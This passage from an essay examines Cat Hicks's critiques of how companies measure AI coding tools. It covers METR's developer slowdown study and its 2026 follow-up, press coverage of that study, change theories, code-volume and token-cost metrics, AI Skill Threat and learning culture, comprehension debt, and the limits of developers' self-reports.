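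The pattern is still plausible. The slowdown shrank as developers expected more help, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they predicted time savings of at least a third. Participants found AI useful for unfamiliar tools and much less useful in code they knew thoroughly. Hicks wondered whether the slowdown came from tasks on which developers were using AI to learn something new, because learning takes time. But the slowdown was larger on familiar tasks, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

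Hicks also asked whether anyone could say AI caused the slowdown if the type of task mattered too. They can, because a cause can have different effects in different circumstances. But an average over these 246 tasks can't predict how AI will affect a particular developer's speed on a given day.

Hicks objected to extending the result from 16 people to developers in general, especially when the paper reported little about them beyond their experience. She didn't dismiss the study for being small, and said that small samples have revealed important mechanisms in biology. Becker and colleagues included a table of conclusions that they said their evidence did not support, starting with the idea that AI fails to speed up "many or most" developers. One participant made a similar point in the discussion of *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. When a commenter accused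 the participant of looking for reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result, the participant replied that the real worry was how other people would misinterpret it.

### Press coverage

Hicks compared three news reports to show how those limits were lost in coverage. She thought the Reuters report was factually accurate but misleading. Reuters said that the developers were working in familiar code, but it called the study "in-depth", which Hicks thought suggested a much larger sample. It also stated as fact that the slowdown came from correcting the AI's suggestions, although METR had offered its explanations as speculation.

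TechRadar wrote in a subheading that experienced developers "aren't getting any benefit from AI". Hicks called this absolutely wrong, since the paper quotes developers describing benefits. She preferred TechCrunch, which wrote that the findings "raise questions about the supposed universal productivity gains" and advised developers not to assume an immediate improvement. However, she quoted without correction TechCrunch's mistaken claim that 56% of the participants had used Cursor before, when in fact 56% had not.

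Fortune compared the study to the race between the tortoise and the hare, with the developers who used AI as the hare. That suggests two groups racing each other, but in the experiment the same developers worked both with and without AI.

### The 2026 follow-up

Hicks predicted that the 19% figure would not prove "terribly reliable". METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and pay of $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. Negative figures in the table mean that tasks took less time when developers could use AI.

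| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original participants | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original participants | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new participants | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, but METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than these estimates. The developers who refused to take part were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

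A few missing tasks like that can change the result completely. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the experiment, AI appears to save nothing.

Becker and colleagues noted in the 2025 paper that heavy AI users might decline to take part, and that one participant was already unlikely to return for that reason. Hicks had not singled out this problem in her critique.

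The follow-up supports several of her other concerns. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so tasks that took the same time did not always produce comparable work. Some also took on different kinds of tasks with AI. Her concern about multitasking became more serious too, because developers now left an agent running while they did something else and then struggled to say how long either task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks that ruled out AI, so letting developers choose what to work on after the coin flip could affect which results METR had, as well as their order.

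The new figures don't settle whether spillover distorted the first experiment. They also can't show that the original 19% was wrong, because the tools had changed and the returning developers were more practiced with AI.

Hicks had suggested that assigning developers, instead of tasks, to conditions would often deal better with unmeasured differences between developers. METR is considering this. It would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the condition, but those assigned to work without AI would have to give it up for every task in the study, so even more might refuse to take part. An effect would also be harder to detect with the same number of people. METR's other options include shorter experiments with higher pay and a return to set tasks, which would lose some of the realism that Hicks admired.

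Since then, the tools have moved much further from those METR tested in early 2025. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Tests of a model's abilities don't show how much time a developer saves, since someone still has to decide what to build and check the result. But with models improving this quickly, the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. METR had already warned in February that, as AI improved, experiments like its own would miss even more of the developers and tasks that benefit most.

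## What Hicks would have companies measure when they adopt AI

Companies have to decide whether to keep paying for AI tools even though no experiment can measure how much time the current ones save. In the CTO Craft Con talk, Hicks advised them to begin with a "change theory", an explicit account of how an action is supposed to lead to an outcome, and to derive their measures from it. In one of her examples, as Biberovic reports, a company gives engineers more time to get used to a programming language. The company expects this to change how they take part in the team's processes, and that change to produce a business result. Hicks argued that everyone works from theories like this but most teams never spell them out, so they measure whatever is visible, quick to collect or "loudest on Slack".

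### What a count of licenses leaves out

The officials who counted power lines in rural America had an unstated change theory: a line would reach a district, households would connect to it, and they would use the electricity. Counting lines tested only the first step, and even a spite line reached the district.

A count of AI licenses has the same weakness. A developer named Dan told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that his employer forced him and his colleagues to switch from a simple code-completion plugin to AI completion, which was more powerful but far less dependable. A dashboard of AI adoption would have counted that switch as progress.

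Hicks also used the early days of electricity to show that every measurement implies a comparison. People judged up to ten electrocutions in a neighborhood differently if they knew twenty neighbors who had died when gas exploded under the sidewalk. Likewise, the failure rate of AI-written code means little until a company compares it with the failure rate of its developers' earlier handwritten code.

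Hicks described three common errors in measuring AI, one of which is treating developers as interchangeable units doing identical work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) supports her criticism with a survey in which 331 developers at Microsoft described what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. The researchers, who used several AI models to help sort the answers, classified 45% as familiar work done faster, 36.9% as work previously beyond the developer's reach, and 12.4% as new kinds of work, such as building for and directing AI agents. Time savings are meaningful only for the familiar work, because the rest has no earlier time to compare with. Since the question was about benefits, the survey can't show how often AI hindered developers.

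Another error is to trust an early jump in code volume. Hicks said research on open-source projects shows that such jumps often settle into different patterns within weeks. The last error is to measure only individuals and ignore how the tool, team, task, project goals and organizational culture affect one another. Hicks said no person could keep track of all these interactions.

Hicks would have companies stop trying to measure everything. She would look for levers (conditions that predict a lot of behavior) or blockers the company can remove, and for outcomes the whole organization can answer for over time. A company can estimate an average effect without understanding every interaction, though, by giving a tool to randomly chosen teams and making the others wait. Comparing the two groups averages over differences in tasks and culture, but the company still needs a theory to decide which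 outcome to compare.

### Turning a pull-request target into a change theory

Suppose a company with 40 teams believes that more AI licenses will produce more pull requests, and that more pull requests are good for business. It can easily check the first claim but is only assuming the second. When managers talk to their teams, they learn that reviewers are approving AI-written changes they don't fully understand, and that 12% of releases need a repair within 30 days.

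They could then write a different theory, which predicts that if each team has two protected hours a week to work through AI-written changes together, developers will start to see learning as part of the job, reviewers will understand more of the code, and fewer faulty changes will reach customers. They would introduce the protected time and track the repair rate as the shared outcome. Twenty randomly chosen teams would start immediately, and the other twenty would wait six months.

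| Step in the theory | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers see learning as part of the job | Share who say the organization treats learning as legitimate work | The share rises no more than in the waiting teams |
| Reviewers understand more of the code | Scores on short quizzes about recent changes | More developers feel supported, but scores stay the same |
| Fewer faulty changes reach customers | Share of releases that need a repair within 30 days | Scores rise, but repairs are as common as in the waiting teams |

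If each team makes 100 releases in the six months, a fall in the repair rate from 12% to 9% would be about three times its standard error. The actual ratio would be smaller, because releases by the same team tend to resemble one another. Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, so the number of pull requests may fall. The managers should decide beforehand how large a fall they would accept. Otherwise, supporters of the program could excuse any loss of output as necessary for learning.

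Hicks thinks a company that already has a bad metric should first describe how it came to use it. She tells leaders to look for the argument they lost, or the story inside the organization that made the bad metric feel safe. If an executive promised the board more pull requests, for example, a better dashboard won't help until someone revises that promise.

### Code volume and token bills

Hicks's warning about code volume matters more as developers produce more code. In June, Orosz (2026) wrote in *Ideas* that developers were producing at least twice as much code as six months earlier, and considered this a problem for quality and reliability. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to an October article by the news site Infobae.

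That figure doesn't show that each engineer delivers 45 times as much value, because some of the code may be longer than necessary or belong to experiments that the company later throws away. But an increase this large is hard to dismiss. Even if the new code took five times as many lines to do the same job, each engineer would still be producing nine times as much working software as in 2024. An outsider would need to know what the code did to judge what the increase was worth.

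Finished projects are easier to judge. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude. The amount of code partly reflects the achievement here, because it indicates the size of a job with a definite end, and the new program can be checked against the old one. Most software work has no finished original to copy, so the speed of a port is a poor guide to how quickly a new product can be built.

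Hicks's claim that early jumps in output often settle down looks weaker now. In a 28-month study, He and colleagues found that developers' output kept growing for months after they started using AI, and Anthropic's increase has lasted much longer than a few weeks. A manager who dismisses a rise in output as a novelty effect could therefore be badly wrong. Hicks's distinction between volume and value has held up better, since Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding only partly reached firms' output.

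A short trial can also make AI look worse than it is. DORA tells companies to expect an initial "productivity dip" when they introduce the tools. The dip and the early jump are both reasons to keep measuring after the first few weeks.

Token bills measure a cost precisely, but a company that treats token use as a sign of success is counting that cost as a benefit. James Shore describes an organization of 170 people whose chief information officer measured a 2.1-fold increase in productivity from AI. Its heaviest users each spent $21,000 a month on tokens. If one of them otherwise costs the company $16,000 a month, tokens raise the total to $37,000, about 2.3 times as much. A 2.1-fold increase in that person's output would then mean about 9% less output per dollar. At $7,000 a month in tokens, which is typical of another organization Shore mentions, the same increase in output would raise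 output per dollar by 46%. These calculations apply the organization's average gain to its heaviest users, who may well have gained more.

Some employers also use such counts to judge people. LeadDev reports that Meta has a performance tool that ties ratings and incentives to AI-driven output. This makes the mistake of measuring only individuals, and it gives them a reason to produce more code whether or not anyone needs it.

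### AI Skill Threat and learning culture

Hicks would have companies focus on learning culture, a team's shared belief that the organization supports learning and counts it as legitimate work. Her main evidence comes from *The New Developer*, a survey that her Pluralsight lab released in October 2023. It introduced "AI Skill Threat", developers' worry that AI will make their skills obsolete or that others will undervalue their work. In her conference slides *Why the psychological science of software teams unlocks the future*, Hicks described developers as worrying that they won't be seen fairly, won't change their skills fast enough, and will lose what they love in their work.

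The slides report that 43% of developers experienced AI Skill Threat. They also describe how the lab built its new measures on existing validated scales, registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and committed to publishing whatever it found.

Hicks and her colleagues put the sample at more than 2,400 professional developers in the slides, more than 3,000 engineers and developers in the paper's abstract, and 3,267 on the website of Hicks's consultancy. The smallest figure may leave out the managers who were surveyed, or count only people who answered the questions about threat. The difference hardly affects precision, since the margin of error on 43% would be about 2 percentage points with 2,400 randomly chosen people and about 1.7 with 3,267. Pluralsight's *AI in Software Development* (2024) puts the share at 45%, which suggests a slightly different group or cutoff.

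The survey compared "thriving" and "contest" cultures. In a thriving culture, people believe good developers learn, and the team cares whether its members feel they belong. In a contest culture, people believe good developers are brilliant by nature, and members have to prove themselves against one another. Threat was lower in thriving cultures than in contest cultures.

In Biberovic's account of the CTO Craft Con talk, Hicks said that teams with strong learning cultures "cut their AI-related identity threat by 50% or more". Hicks's slides show 32% for thriving culture and 63% for contest culture, but these figures can be read in two ways. If they are changes in threat, a thriving culture is associated with a reduction of about a third. If they are the shares of developers who felt threatened, the share in thriving cultures is about half that in contest cultures, but comparing the best culture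 with the worst exaggerates what an ordinary team could gain by improving.

"Cut" is also too strong a word for a survey finding, because the same people described both their team and their fears. Suppose that team culture has no effect on whether developers feel threatened by AI, and that half of all developers are optimists. Among the optimists, 80% call their team supportive and 20% feel threatened. Among the pessimists, 20% call their team supportive and 70% feel threatened. Then 30% of developers who call their team supportive will feel threatened, compared with 60% of the rest, only because optimists tend to answer both questions more positively.

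The survey's statistical models don't remove this problem. Hicks's slides present mediation analyses, which estimate how much of the link between two things passes through a third. One connects contest culture to imposterism, the feeling of being a fraud, and imposterism to AI Skill Threat. But a simple chain in the other direction, from threat through imposterism to contest culture, would produce the same pattern of correlations. People who are afraid of AI may start to feel like frauds and see their colleagues as rivals. Answers collected at one time can't show which came first, so they don't justify the slides' claim that thriving cultures "drive better outcomes".

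Researchers could improve the test fairly simply by comparing each developer's fear of AI with the learning culture as described by everyone else on the team. One person's optimism would then no longer affect both answers. Hicks (2026), in *What helps an identity crisis?*, describes norms as shared group beliefs that shape how people judge their workplace and the actions of others. If learning culture is shared, a developer's colleagues should be able to report it too.

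Hicks has since found the correlation between learning culture and team effectiveness in several engineering organizations, which makes it unlikely to be a fluke but doesn't show what causes it. She also says teams need to pass a threshold of learning culture to reach the highest level of effectiveness. A strong correlation alone could produce that pattern, because few of the most effective teams would then have a weak learning culture. To establish a threshold, researchers would have to show that improvements below it make little difference.

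Lower AI Skill Threat isn't always a good sign, because a company that looks only at threat could miss developers who are being excluded. According to Hicks's slides, developers from racial minorities reported nearly twice as much AI Skill Threat as others, yet they were more likely to be learning AI skills. Women and LGBTQ+ developers were less likely to be learning these skills, and their teams more often left them out of AI adoption.

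The fear may also be justified, since developers whose bonuses depend on AI-driven output have good reason to worry about being judged unfairly. *Organizational Fairness is a precondition for good problem-solving cultures* (Hicks, 2026) fits this objection because it puts fair treatment first. An employer that plans to evaluate developers unfairly should change the plan before trying to reassure them.

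### The pilot intervention

Pluralsight tested a way to reduce the threat with 32 people on three of its own teams. Each team held a 90-minute "pre-mortem", a meeting in which people imagine that a project has failed and work out why. Participants pictured their worst case for AI a year ahead, traced its causes, chose the most serious one and agreed on steps to prevent it. They completed the AI Skill Threat questionnaire before and after the meeting.

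Threat fell, but the change was not statistically significant. Scores rose by 0.27 points for learning culture and 0.44 for belonging. The teams had started near the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The study had no comparison group, and the people who ran the meetings also ran the survey, so participants may have answered more favorably out of politeness or because an open conversation had put them in a good mood. Pluralsight called the change in learning culture and belonging "an observational difference with a small sample size", but elsewhere in the same article wrote that the meetings "helped to increase" learning culture.

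Pluralsight also warned that threat might rise slightly just after a pre-mortem, because talking about a fear can make it stronger before people act on it. That may be true, but it would let a company count a fall in threat as success without counting a rise as failure. A fair test would set a date by which threat must be lower than in teams that held no pre-mortem.

The meetings were still useful for finding blockers. Forty-four percent of the developers said neither they nor their teammates used AI tools, and some wanted clearer rules about what they could use. Participants also feared that exaggerated claims about AI would lead to unrealistic expectations and job losses. A company could act on these answers without knowing whether the pre-mortem reduced anyone's anxiety. The figures are old, since the teams met in late 2023, before AI agents were in common use.

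A much bolder claim, from the description of ADI Pod's podcast interview *The Psychology of Software Teams with Dr. Cat Hicks* (2026), is that teams which eased the pressure to produce, so that people had time to learn, got about a year and a half ahead of the others. This figure needs the same scrutiny as a vendor's percentage speedup, because teams able to slow down may already have had better managers, more money or easier deadlines.

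### Overproduction Pressure and comprehension debt

As AI writes more code, some people also worry that nobody will understand it. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines its title term as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. Storey (2026), a software engineering researcher, calls a similar problem "cognitive debt" and lists warning signs, such as team members hesitating to change the code for fear of unintended consequences, or relying on one or two colleagues who know how it works. She also asks how to measure the debt.

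On 28 July 2026, Hicks responded to this discussion in a newsletter post titled "We need more than a metaphor". She wanted to look past symptoms to causes, and offered a "field-tested" survey measure of one possible cause, Overproduction Pressure, her term for an organizational condition that can erode developers' understanding of their code. Heavybit's October podcast *Brains in Jars with Dr. Cat Hicks* describes both this pressure and "learning debt" as keeping software teams from using AI well.

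The measure fits Hicks's idea of a lever, because managers can reduce the pressure to produce. It doesn't measure comprehension itself, since a team under heavy pressure may still understand its code well, and a relaxed team may have stopped reading what its AI agents write.

A quiz can test comprehension more directly. Osmani describes a trial of 52 engineers in which those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't. A company could survey its teams about pressure in January and quiz them about their own code then and again in June. If Hicks is right, among teams with similar January scores, those under more pressure in January should do worse in June. Measuring pressure first matters because teams that don't understand their code could fall behind and then feel rushed. If pressure didn't predict later scores, the survey might still identify an unpleasant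 workplace, but it would be a poor diagnostic for comprehension debt.

### What developers can report about themselves

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported by developers. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) treats surveys of whether developers feel more productive, along with lines of code and closed tickets, as flawed ways to judge the tools. METR's participants, for example, believed AI had saved them time when their tasks had taken longer.

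Hicks argues for asking people anyway because they know things the records leave out. Her group made this point against the model behind the "ghost engineer" claim. She said at CTO Craft Con that the aim was enough shared understanding for people to tell leaders what is actually happening, which she considered more useful than any dashboard.

This is a good defense of asking about learning culture and threat, because both are beliefs. Commit records can't show whether a developer thinks it is safe to spend an afternoon learning. It is a much weaker defense of asking developers how productive or effective they are, because their answers can be wrong, as METR's participants' were. Hicks's strongest claims for learning culture rely on both kinds of answer, using one for the supposed cause and the other for the result. A company that wants to test those claims should ask developers about the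 culture but measure the outcome another way, such as by repair rates or customer complaints.

A company should also avoid tying bonuses to the culture score. If a department head's pay depended on how many developers said learning was legitimate work, the easiest way to raise the number would be to let developers know which answer was expected.
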